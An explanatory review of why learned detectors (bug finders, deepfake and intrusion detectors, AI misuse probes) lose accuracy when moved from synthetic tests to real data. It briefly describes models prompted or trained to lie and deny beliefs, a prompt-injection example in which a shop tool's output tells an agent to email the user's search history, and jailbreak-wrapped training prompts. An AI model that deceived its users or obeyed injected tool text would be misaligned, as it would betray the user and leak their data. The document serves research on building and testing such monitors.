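# The reliability of learned detectors tested only on synthetic data

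## What are learned detectors, synthetic tests and distribution shift?

A learned detector is a classifier trained from examples to flag something rare or harmful, such as a bug in a program, a deepfake video, a request for help with a cyberattack or a lie told by an AI model. Spam filters and credit card fraud alarms are familiar examples. Before relying on a detector, people need to know how often it is right, which requires test cases with known answers. Real cases are often too scarce, so developers make their own. They plant bugs in working code, have a language model write harmful requests, or instruct a model to lie. They then use the detector's score on these synthetic cases to estimate how well it will perform in real use.

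*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) describes bug detectors that were more than 90% accurate on planted bugs but practically useless on real software repositories. The paper attributes this to distribution shift, a difference between the cases in a detector's training or test data and the cases it later receives.

### From training data to a flag

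Google DeepMind built a detector for prompts that ask Gemini, its language model, for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to detect because they look much like requests from people defending a network, and somewhat like everyday coding questions (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

The training data is a collection of prompts, each labelled 1 for an attack or 0 for a benign request. The researchers run every prompt through the language model and record the numbers it computes internally. A small classifier turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply as the score approaches the wrong label. The parameters then stay fixed. If a new prompt's score exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene instead of letting the answer continue.

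Developers choose a classifier's threshold separately from training it. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on a validation set by minimising a weighted sum of the share of benign prompts flagged and the share of attacks missed, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary requests. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more benign prompts. Developers have to judge how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more attack, so two developers with the same classifier could reasonably choose different thresholds.

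The Gemini detector is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states instead of its text. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its layers, represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activation vector. The simplest probe takes the vectors x₁ … xₙ from one layer, multiplies each by a single learned weight vector w, and averages:

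score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

A squashing function then maps the result, plus a learned constant, to a number between 0 and 1. More elaborate probes give some tokens more weight than others, or keep only the highest-scoring stretch of text, which helps when a long document contains one harmful passage. Probes need little extra compute because the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than running a second language model as the monitor. But the developer needs access to the monitored model's internals.

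A text classifier works from the words alone. McKenzie and colleagues built some by fine-tuning: they replaced a language model's final layer with a classification layer and retrained the whole model on labelled examples. They built others by prompting, which means giving an off-the-shelf model the text and two possible verdicts. The score depends on which verdict the model gives the higher probability of coming next. A prompted classifier has not been trained on labelled examples of its target, so it is a learned detector only in a loose sense, but it needs the same testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built by fine-tuning. One classifier checks the user's input, and another rescores the model's answer after every token and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. Developers can also combine a text classifier with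 a probe, as Kramár and colleagues do. They use a probe to score every case and send only those with uncertain, mid-range scores, less than a tenth of the total, to a prompted language model.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
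| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all requests that are harmful, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful requests that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 80 of 179, or about 45%, so slightly more than half of the flagged requests are harmless.

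Plain accuracy is a poor guide here. The detector in the table classifies 98.8% of requests correctly, but one that never flags anything would get 99%. This is why He et al. report precision and recall. Another option is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless requests that aren't flagged. It is 89.5% for the detector in the table and 50% for the one that never flags anything.

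One formula ties the quantities together. It appears, for example, in *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*, an article on how to evaluate software that ranks embryos, with specificity (one minus the false positive rate) in place of the false positive rate:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence enters directly, so the same detector has lower precision wherever harmful cases are rarer.

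All of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table is enough to find a range for the AUROC, but not its exact value. Of the 990,000 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, 79.2% have only the harmful request above the threshold, so they are ranked correctly, and 0.2% have only the harmless one above it, so they are ranked wrongly. In the rest, both requests fall on the same side of the threshold, and their order depends on their exact scores. The AUROC therefore lies between 0.792 and 0.998.

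AUROC compares one harmful case with one harmless case, so it doesn't reflect how rare harmful cases are. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a clinical prediction study, pairs it with average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall. It does so because a model can have a high AUROC and still be mostly wrong among its top-ranked patients. Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate is also useful alongside AUROC. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues reached a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but at a false positive rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations.

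Calibration is separate from ranking. A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the requests with a score of 0.7 are harmful. Doubling the log-odds of every score would preserve the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, but a calibrated detector would no longer be calibrated.

### How researchers make synthetic test cases

Synthetic test conditions are test cases that someone made instead of collecting them from real use. In software, people usually make them by injecting faults into real code. A script takes a working program and replaces one variable with another that is also available at that point in the code. Earlier work reviewed by He and colleagues put one, three or five such bugs into each program. The script records where it put each bug, so no one has to label the cases by hand, but the labels assume that each change broke something. The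 recall figures for *DeepBugs* (2018), a detector that uses the names in a program to find bugs such as swapped arguments and wrong operators, count every seeded bug as a real one.

Language models can also write examples from scratch. McKenzie and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for conversations with high or low stakes, but the first attempts relied too heavily on telltale words. They then had the model invent situations and write messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages, and discarded examples dominated by such words. Sharma and colleagues started from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a "constitution". A language model wrote questions and answers for each topic, and further steps translated them, paraphrased them or put them inside jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get around a model's safeguards.

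The quickest way to produce examples of lying and other misconduct by a model is to use instructions or role-play. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) take trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. They ask each question again under a prompt that encourages honesty and under one that induces lying through pressure, role-play or a direct order. With 64 prompts of each type, they produce about 5,000 samples.

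AI agents act through software tools, so testing them synthetically requires simulated environments. In one staged exchange from InjecAgent, a public test set, a user asks an assistant to look up a laptop in an online shop, and the shop's tool returns text containing an instruction to email the user's recent search history to a third person. Researchers also train models to misbehave. Cooney and colleagues built 13 of these "model organisms", including some that act on a belief about the user's gender and deny it when asked.

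Training data and test data can differ in origin, and whether a test is synthetic is often a matter of degree. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes entirely on text generated by GPT-4o but tested them on six outside datasets, five of which consist of natural text, so their test is mostly not synthetic. It is not quite a sample of real use either, because GPT-4o supplied the labels and the researchers removed ambiguous conversations and balanced each dataset to half high-stakes and half low-stakes.

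"Synthetic" can also describe the media that a deepfake detector looks for. Every positive case in the detector's test set is synthetic in that sense, however the set was built. The distinction that matters for reliability is between fakes that researchers generated for the test and fakes that they collected after other people had made and circulated them.

There are good reasons to use synthetic cases. Real positives can be very rare. He and colleagues cite a ratio of about one buggy program to 2,000 correct ones. They got 336 real variable mix-ups for their test set by searching the change histories of open-source projects, and used a script to generate 147,409 for training. Some real examples are too dangerous to collect, such as successful requests for help with chemical weapons. Privacy also limits access to real data, and *DC-Check* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022) names healthcare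 and finance as fields where restricted access leads people to use synthetic data. Other positives may be in a company's logs but unlabeled, because no one has read the logs. Some may not exist yet. Cooney and colleagues say that researchers have no examples of the systems they worry about most, highly capable models with aims their developers did not intend.

Synthetic tests are also useful for comparing two detectors on identical cases, or for probing a specific condition that rarely turns up in collected data. Cooney and colleagues regard their set of prompted lies mainly as a tool for relative comparison. Problems arise when someone treats a detector's absolute score on such a test as a forecast of how it will perform on real data.

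### Kinds of distribution shift

The distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination of an input x and its correct label y. A shift is any change in this distribution between settings. Terminology varies between fields, but *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) credits Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) with a common vocabulary for covariate, label and concept shift.

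Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of a label given an input, P(y|x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the classifier has only learned a rule for inputs like its training photographs, and its output on other inputs may be arbitrary.

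Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in the prevalence of each class, P(y), while the distribution of cases within each class stays the same. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), a survey, gives the example of a training set with a much smaller share of fraudulent transactions than the test set. Pure label shift changes precision but not recall or the false positive rate, because each of those two rates is calculated within a single class. AUROC is computed from the same two rates, so it doesn't change either.

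Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), which means that the same input should now get a different label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a changed cut-off. If the value above which a case counts as positive is raised, some former positives become negatives, although the cases themselves have not changed. A company causes the same kind of shift for its own detector when it rewrites its misuse policy. Unlabelled inputs do not show this change, so updating the detector requires new labels.

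Sometimes an entirely new kind of case appears. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving system trained on a set of street scenes that has no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, every answer the system can give is wrong. The problem is milder for a detector with only two labels, since a new attack technique still belongs under "harmful", even though nothing in the training data resembles it.

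Data is "in-distribution" when it comes from the same source as the training data and "out-of-distribution" when it comes from a different one. Ferreira and colleagues warn against equating "out-of-distribution" with "dangerous", since a detector may handle many out-of-distribution inputs correctly and get in-distribution ones wrong.

Moving from synthetic to real cases usually involves several of these shifts at once. In the planted-bug example, real repositories contain a much smaller proportion of bugs than a balanced test set, which is label shift. Real bugs also look different from random swaps, and this difference is harder to classify. If an odd pattern in the code indicates a bug among planted examples but is harmless in real programs, then P(y|x) has changed for code with that pattern. Formally, that is concept shift, even though the definition of a bug is the same.

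### The assumption behind a test score

A test score predicts performance in use if the test cases and the cases in use come from the same distribution. Recall on the test set is then an ordinary estimate from a sample, and adding test cases makes it more precise. If the distributions differ, the added precision applies only to recall on the test distribution. A hundred thousand planted bugs give a very precise estimate of a detector's recall on planted bugs, but its recall on real bugs could still be almost anything.

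The standard way to evaluate a classifier does not check this assumption. Researchers shuffle a dataset, train on most of it and test on the rest. This shows whether the detector has merely memorised its training examples, but shuffling also makes the two parts alike. If one script planted all the bugs, or one language model wrote all the harmful requests, its quirks will appear in both parts, and a detector that relies on them will still do well on the test.

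Real data can have the same defect. Seedat and colleagues describe how researchers early in the Covid-19 pandemic compared scans of infected patients with a widely used set of healthy chest scans, without realising that the healthy scans came from children. The resulting models distinguished adults from children. Randomly splitting the pooled scans into training and test sets could not have exposed the error, because age and diagnosis would be just as closely correlated in both sets.

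A leave-one-source-out test trains on all data sources but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied it to probes for malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Under random five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the shuffled data serves once as the test set, a probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Holding out whole datasets lowered this to 0.912, partly because most of the datasets contain only one class, so a classifier can infer the label by recognising the dataset. After merging two near-identical datasets, Fomin had six with only malicious prompts, five with only benign ones and six with both. The lower figure is more believable, but every held-out source was a public benchmark, and real users' prompts may differ from all of them.

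## How much performance is lost when real cases replace synthetic ones?

Fomin held out whole datasets, which shows how well a detector performs on a new benchmark. Measuring the loss in real use requires real cases, and two fields, bug detection and deepfake detection, have enough of them. Programmers leave a record of a bug when they fix it, and journalists, fact-checkers and social media users have reported many deepfakes already in circulation.

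### From planted bugs to real ones

The study by He and colleagues is especially useful because it changes one property of the test at a time. They took CuBERT, a language model pretrained on source code, and fine-tuned it to detect variable misuse in Python functions, where the programmer has written one variable in place of another. Half of the training functions were correct and half contained a randomly planted bug. They then ran the classifier on three test sets. One combined 336 correct functions with 336 planted bugs. For another they kept the correct functions but replaced the planted bugs with 336 real ones. The last had the same real bugs and 61,539 correct functions. He and colleagues report these results:

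| Test set | Correct functions | Buggy functions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs, balanced | 336 | 336 | 94% | 91% |
| Real bugs, balanced | 336 | 336 | 87% | 35% |
| Real bugs, imbalanced | 61,539 | 336 | 3% | 35% |

When real bugs replaced planted ones, recall fell by 56 percentage points but precision fell by only 7. The number of bugs found dropped from roughly 305 to roughly 120, and the detector missed almost two-thirds of the real bugs. Both balanced tests used the same correct functions, so the number of false alarms should not have changed, and the percentages are consistent with about 18 in each test. Precision fell so little because 120 hits still far outnumber 18 false alarms, so anyone who looked only at precision would not have noticed the missed bugs.

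Adding correct functions to the test set left recall at 35%, because the classifier and the bugs were the same, but precision fell sharply. The classifier still flagged about 5% of correct functions, and 5% of 61,539 is more than 3,000 false alarms. Even this test was easier than practice, because it had one bug for every 183 correct functions, while He and colleagues cite a ratio of about 1 to 2,000 for real code.

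Other models trained on planted bugs also had low precision. A graph neural network, which reads a program as a set of linked elements, had 1.3% precision and 36% recall on the imbalanced set. He and colleagues also tried BugLab, a system that learns which bugs to plant instead of choosing them at random. A network trained on BugLab's bugs found more of the real bugs (51%), but its precision was only 1.2%. On other types of bug, CuBERT trained on planted examples had 10% precision and 49% recall for wrong operators, and 1% precision and 40% recall for swapped arguments.

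### Why rarity lowers precision

The formula given earlier for precision comes from counting flags. If a detector screens N inputs, it makes recall × prevalence × N correct flags and false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × N false alarms. Precision is correct flags divided by all flags, so N cancels. Dividing correct flags by false alarms instead gives a version that is easier to work out by hand:

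correct flags per false alarm = (recall / false positive rate) × (positives per negative)

In a balanced test, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate makes 95 correct flags for every false alarm, so its precision is about 99%. With one positive per 2,000 negatives, the same detector makes about 21 false alarms for each correct flag, and its precision is about 4.5%. If recall also falls to 40% on real cases, there are 50 false alarms for each correct flag.

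| Positives to negatives | Precision at 95% recall | Precision at 40% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 1 to 100 | 49% | 29% |
| 1 to 2,000 | 4.5% | 2% |

In the balanced row, recall falls by more than half, but precision changes by little more than a percentage point. With one positive for every 2,000 negatives, a detector with 95% recall would need a false positive rate below 0.05% for half of its flags to be correct. A test with a few hundred negatives is too small to establish a rate that low.

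Stefan Axelsson made this base-rate argument well known in computer security with a 2000 paper on intrusion detection. He concluded that, because attacks are a tiny share of the events in a system's logs, the false alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a 2026 review by Jia, Yuan and colleagues, applies the same formula to deepfakes. If 1% of the media are synthetic and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, only 48% of the items it flags will be synthetic.

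The formula also fits the bug results. The balanced test with real bugs implies a false positive rate of about 5.2%. With that rate and 35% recall, the formula predicts a precision of 3.5% on the imbalanced set, very close to what He and colleagues measured. At a ratio of 1 bug to 2,000 correct examples, the same detector's precision would be about 0.3%.

A developer who knows how rare the positives are can therefore calculate this part of the loss in advance. The calculation assumes that the false positive rate stays the same, which is reasonable here because both sets of correct functions came from the same projects. That assumption may fail if ordinary inputs in use differ from the negatives in the test. The fall in recall cannot be predicted from the planted-bug results, and He and colleagues needed real bugs to measure it.

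### What training on real bugs recovered

He et al. then added a second training phase. After learning from about 147,000 planted variable misuses, the model trained on 626 real ones mixed with 118,888 correct functions. On the imbalanced test set, precision rose from 3% to 65%, but recall fell from 35% to 14%. In approximate counts, the model raised 3,470 flags before the second phase, of which 119 were real bugs, and 71 flags after it, of which 46 were real bugs.

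Some of this change comes from the model flagging less code, which a developer could also achieve by raising the threshold. Average precision covers every threshold, so flagging less code would not raise it by itself. It rose from 5 to 21 on a scale of 100, so the model became better at ranking real bugs above correct code, though it was still far from reliable.

In a control experiment, the second phase had realistic imbalance but used planted bugs. Precision reached 36% and recall only 6%. Learning that bugs are rare therefore explains part of the gain in precision, while the real examples raised precision further and more than doubled recall. But a model trained only on the real set, without the first phase, never flagged a variable misuse.

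The benefit varied with the type of bug. For wrong operators, precision rose from 10% to 52%, while recall fell from 49% to 44%. For swapped arguments, precision reached 74%, but the model found 14 of 246 bugs. Its average precision on swapped arguments was not clearly better than after training on planted bugs alone.

He and colleagues also ran the final models on the latest versions of open-source projects that they had not used for training, and inspected 100 warnings of each type by hand:

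| Bug type | Real bugs | Code quality issues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable misuse | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong operator | 6 | 80 | 14 |
| Swapped arguments | 17 | 3 | 80 |

The researchers count warnings about quality issues, such as unused variables, as correct. This gives a precision of 60% for variable misuse, close to the 65% on the test set. Including quality issues makes a much bigger difference for wrong operators, where most warnings concerned unconventional comparisons that rarely cause errors. After the researchers filtered those out, a new sample of 100 warnings contained 37 bugs and 52 false alarms. A programmer looking only for bugs would find these detectors less useful than the reported precision suggests.

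For swapped arguments, even the test on real bugs overestimated precision, which was 74% in the test but 20% in the scan. Most of the false alarms involved project-specific functions that the model had not seen in training. The test set may also have raised precision because it included only projects in which the researchers had already found a bug, so bugs were probably more common in it than in an arbitrary project. Recall for the scan is unknown because no one knows how many bugs the models missed.

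*How to Train Your Neural Bug Detector*, a later paper, also notes that detectors trained on artificial bugs usually underperform on real ones. It compares training on real bug fixes, artificial bugs and mixtures of the two at several scales.

In vulnerability detection, dataset errors also inflate scores. *Out of Distribution Out of Luck* (2026) cites earlier findings that 20–71% of the labels in current vulnerability datasets are wrong and that many examples are duplicates. Models can then score well on a held-out part of the same dataset by exploiting accidental patterns. The researchers built a separate, manually checked test set called BenchVul, covering the 25 software weaknesses that the security organisation MITRE ranks as most dangerous. BenchVul is balanced, so precision measured on it still needs correcting for how rare vulnerabilities are in practice.

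### Laboratory deepfakes and circulating ones

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between laboratory fakes and fakes that people had circulated. Its dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media or the detection platform TrueMedia.org flagged as possibly manipulated in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and covers 52 languages. Seven people labelled it by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation, and they excluded anything they could not settle.

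The researchers then tested three open-source detectors for each medium and compared the results with each detector's scores on the test data from its original publication. The averages below come from the researchers' figures for individual detectors, and the last column gives the best commercial product they tested.

| Medium | AUROC on original test data | AUROC on circulating media | AUROC after fine-tuning on circulating media | AUROC of best commercial detector |
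|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues summarise the first two columns as drops of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The audio and image figures are correct, but their results for individual video detectors show a drop of about 41%. These percentages understate the loss, because random guessing scores 0.5, not 0. The 48% drop for audio took the detectors from almost perfect ranking to almost random ranking.

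The collection is probably harder than a random sample of what circulates, because people often submitted media when they could not tell whether it was real. It includes only photographs and videos with realistic faces. The labels also contain errors. A second check of a sample found disagreements over 6.6% of the video labels, 7.9% of the audio labels and 9% of the image labels, mostly about whether a case was clear enough to label. When the source of an audio clip was unknown, the team labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of manipulation and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. This gives commercial audio detectors an advantage they would not have in real use.

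Media from the internet also differ from laboratory data in many ways, and Chandra and colleagues could isolate the effects of only some of these differences. Two of the video detectors were on average 21% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator. After fine-tuning on data that included such clips, the gap was 5%. Background music, which is often added to fakes, still lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned audio detectors by 18%.

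Smaller or narrower studies also found detectors unreliable. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes Chameleon, a test set of images collected from online communities. The images had fooled people, and leading detectors score close to chance on them. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) gave professional investigators six publicly available tools to try on authentic, tampered and AI-generated images. The forensic analysis tools caught most fakes but flagged many authentic images, while the AI classifiers flagged few authentic images but missed many fakes. The investigators' own judgement was better than that of any tool.

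### New generators and repeated compression

Fakes from 2024 cannot show how well detectors work on videos from current generators. Researchers also rarely know which generator made a circulating video or how often platforms have recompressed it. In 2026 several groups therefore made new test videos under controlled conditions. These tests are also synthetic, but they show which changes cause a detector to fail.

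*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors on 2,420 clips of a single person speaking in public, made by seven recent generators, and 271 matching real clips. All nine had been trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated faces from 2019. Their AUROC averaged 0.84 on CelebDF++, a 2025 benchmark of face swaps and animated faces, but 0.56 on the new clips. One detector fell from 0.94 to 0.50, and the highest score on the new clips was 0.70. Besides coming from different generators, the fakes in the two test sets also differ in kind. A face swap alters part of a real video, while the seven generators produce the whole scene, so a detector that relies on traces around a replaced face may have nothing to detect.

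Shykula and colleagues also compared two detectors' performance on clips from open-source and commercial generators. AUROC fell from 0.57 on the open-source clips to 0.35 on the commercial ones for one detector, and from 0.71 to 0.48 for the other. An AUROC of 0.35 means that the first detector tended to rate the commercial generators' videos as more authentic than real ones. Part of the drop may come from content, since the commercial clips omit official statements, one of the benchmark's three scene types.

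*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) found much the same with generated footage of crisis events. The seven detectors it tested had AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.99 on public benchmarks. On the new footage, their average AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.57 across open-source generators and from 0.44 to 0.54 across commercial ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, they caught on average 6.0–7.5% of the open-source fakes and 2.8–6.4% of the commercial ones, compared with the 5% that flagging videos at random would have caught.

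In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured the compression settings of six platforms, including TikTok, WhatsApp and X, and put 10,000 real and manipulated videos through one to twenty simulated reposts. Some of the real videos have camera flaws, such as noise in low light, that resemble traces of generation. None of the 18 detectors tested caught more than 15% of the fakes at a false positive rate of 1%.

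Liu and colleagues partly separated the effect of new generators and content from the effect of compression. Before any compression, new generators and content lowered the AUROC of the detector Skyra-RL from 0.74 to 0.63. The AUROC of WaveRep, a detector that relies on fine pixel-level traces, fell from 0.93 to almost 0.5 within five rounds of compression. Because these figures come from different detectors, they don't show how much each cause contributes to the total loss, but they show that either alone can be serious.

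Liu and colleagues' results also show why AUROC alone is not enough to choose a detector. The detector with the highest AUROC, D3 at 0.69, caught only 1.3% of fakes at a false positive rate of 1%, about what random flagging would achieve. WaveRep had a lower AUROC, 0.64, but caught 14% at the same false positive rate. If one video in a hundred were fake, about one in eight of the videos it flagged at that setting would be fake.

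The developers' default thresholds also worked poorly on these videos. At its default, WaveRep accepted 99.5% of real videos but caught only 12% of fakes, while another detector, FIRE, flagged every video. A different threshold could stop FIRE from flagging everything, but its scores would still rank fakes above real videos only slightly more often than chance (AUROC 0.55).

### Detectors that lose less

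Large losses are not inevitable. In the comparison by Chandra and colleagues, the best commercial detectors reached accuracies of 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images, well ahead of the unmodified open-source detectors, although the companies had not seen the test data. Fine-tuning also raised the average AUROC of the open-source audio detectors from near chance to 0.90, and the AUROC of the best open-source video detector from 0.63 to 0.82. Chandra and colleagues infer that the commercial advantage may come mainly from better training data.

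Fine-tuning helped image detectors much less, probably because the collection contained so few images. The fine-tuned detectors also had an easier test than they would face in use, because their training data (60% of the collection) and test data (the other 40%) came from the same platforms and the same year.

Breadth of training data seems to matter for images too. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal features of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The classifiers reached a mean average precision of 0.96 on a benchmark dominated by GANs, an older type of generator, and 0.92 on images from recent diffusion models. On this measure, perfect ranking scores 1 and random ranking scores about 0.5 on a balanced set. Classifiers trained on diffusion images scored only 0.42 on the GAN benchmark. Willi and colleagues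 contrast this with Community Forensics, a detector that was trained on images from thousands of generators and transfers well to new ones. They conclude that broad coverage appears important, though the detectors they compare differ in design as well as training data.

Some video detectors also transfer well from a narrow training set. Jia and colleagues report that DeCoF, which looks for inconsistencies between frames, did so after training on videos from a single open-source generator. It averaged between 86% and 96% accuracy on five other systems, including Sora, Veo and Kling, depending on which generator supplied the training data. Image detectors retrained on one source reached at most 67% on a related benchmark. A change of generator can make the task easier for some detectors and harder for others. In a larger comparison, the AUROC of one video model fell from 0.89 on clips generated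 from a still image to 0.61 on clips from commercial generators, while that of another rose from 0.76 to 0.87.

A detector that handles one kind of change well may handle another poorly. Jia and colleagues tested image detectors on unseen models and on unfamiliar kinds of content. SAFE, a detector with about 96% accuracy on each of three standard benchmarks, reached 88% on unseen models but only 59% on unfamiliar content. On the RRDataset benchmark, performance fell even further when images were recaptured with another device. Several detectors that rely on frequency patterns or on reconstructing the image caught fewer than half of the recaptured fakes, and one caught only 0.1%. After adaptation to RRDataset, a detector called DRCT had 90% accuracy overall but caught 64% of the recaptured fakes.

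Fine-tuning can also help mainly on data that resembles the training data. On AEGIS, a benchmark of generated videos, it raised one vision-language model's macro-F1, which weights real and fake videos equally, from 0.43 to 0.82 on videos like those in its training data. On the benchmark's hard set, the score rose only from 0.52 to 0.55.

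## What do detectors learn from synthetic examples that fails later?

Training increases the weight on any feature that reduces errors on the training examples, including features that come from how people made them. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the test data but has no stable link to what the detector is meant to find. Synthetic data often contains shortcuts because its positives and negatives come from different processes, which can leave artefacts on only one class.

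### A worked example with two features

Suppose a detector uses two features of each input, and half of the test cases are harmful. The first feature is the real signal, with a mean of +1 in harmful cases and −1 in harmless ones, and a standard deviation of 1. The second is an artefact with the same means but a standard deviation of 0.5. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed.

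The artefact separates the classes better. A detector that used only the artefact would be 97.7% accurate, and one that used only the real signal would be 84.1% accurate. The best linear rule weights each feature by the distance between its class means divided by its variance. That gives 2/1 = 2 for the signal and 2/0.25 = 8 for the artefact, a ratio of 1 to 4:

score = signal + 4 × artefact

The detector flags inputs that score above 0. Harmful cases score 1 + 4 = 5 on average, and harmless ones score −5. The variance within each class is 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5, so the standard deviation is about 2.24. Both averages are therefore about 2.24 standard deviations from the threshold, which makes the detector 98.7% accurate.

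Suppose the artefact takes its harmless value in every real input, with a mean of −1 and the same spread as before. Harmful cases then score 1 − 4 = −3 on average, below the threshold, and the detector catches only 9% of them.

| Detector | Accuracy in synthetic test | AUROC in synthetic test | Recall in use | False positive rate in use | AUROC in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and artefact, weighted 1 to 4 | 98.7% | 0.999 | 9% | 1.3% | 0.74 |
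| Real signal only | 84.1% | 0.92 | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |

A developer who compared these two detectors on the synthetic test would choose the one that does worse in use. Moving its threshold to −4, halfway between the new averages, would only partly fix it, because it would catch 67% of harmful cases and still flag 33% of harmless ones. The artefact no longer helps to tell harmful cases from harmless ones, but the rule still multiplies its random variation by four, which obscures much of the real signal.

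As with the planted bugs, precision in a balanced test would hide the problem, since 88% of the flags would still be correct.

The artefact can also cause false positives. If every input in deployment carried the artefact's harmful value, recall would stay at 98.7%, but the detector would flag 91% of harmless inputs.

### Simulated network attacks

An early example comes from computer security, where MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detection systems in 1999 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes a test bed that imitated the network of a small government site. The organisers launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types against it.

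Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, tested this data with a detector so simple that it should not have worked. It read one byte from the first packet of each incoming connection. It recorded the values that byte took in attack-free training traffic, then raised an alarm at any new value. The version that read the third byte of the sender's address caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the original evaluation had caught 40–55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

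The simulation's attack-free traffic contained only 29 outside addresses, so an attacker's address was usually new, which helped give the attack away. On a real university server, Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 addresses, and more than half of them first appeared in the second half of the recording. The "time to live" value, a counter that stops lost packets from circulating forever, also gave attacks away. In many attacks it was exactly one lower than in the background traffic, probably because the organisers had generated attacks and background on different machines.

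The researchers then mixed traffic from the university server into both the training and the test data:

| Byte examined | Attacks caught, simulated traffic | False alarms, simulated traffic | Attacks caught, mixed traffic | False alarms, mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to live | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
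| Destination port, high byte | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1,664 |

In the last row, the detector caught the same number of attacks but went from no false alarms to 1,664. The simulated background was too uniform, so the original test also underestimated false alarms. The remaining detections were easier to explain. For example, the only attack that the versions reading the sender's address still caught was one that forges addresses from unassigned blocks.

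The mixed test has its own limits, since the real traffic came from one server and the attacks were still simulated. But Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, also found many of the same artefacts using a different tool. They noted that researchers had used the data widely despite its known flaws.

### File formats in image datasets

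In image detection, the file format can reveal the label. Photographs are usually JPEG files, which discard some detail and leave faint compression patterns, while researchers tend to save generated images as PNG files, which lose nothing. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists six common datasets in which all or most of the real images had been JPEG-compressed and the generated ones had not. One of them, GenImage, combines ImageNet photographs with the output of eight generators.

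Grommelt and colleagues trained detectors on GenImage and then compressed the generated test images. Even light compression, at a quality setting of 95, made the detectors miss many more fakes. The detector trained on images from BigGAN, an older generator, classified all the compressed fakes as real.

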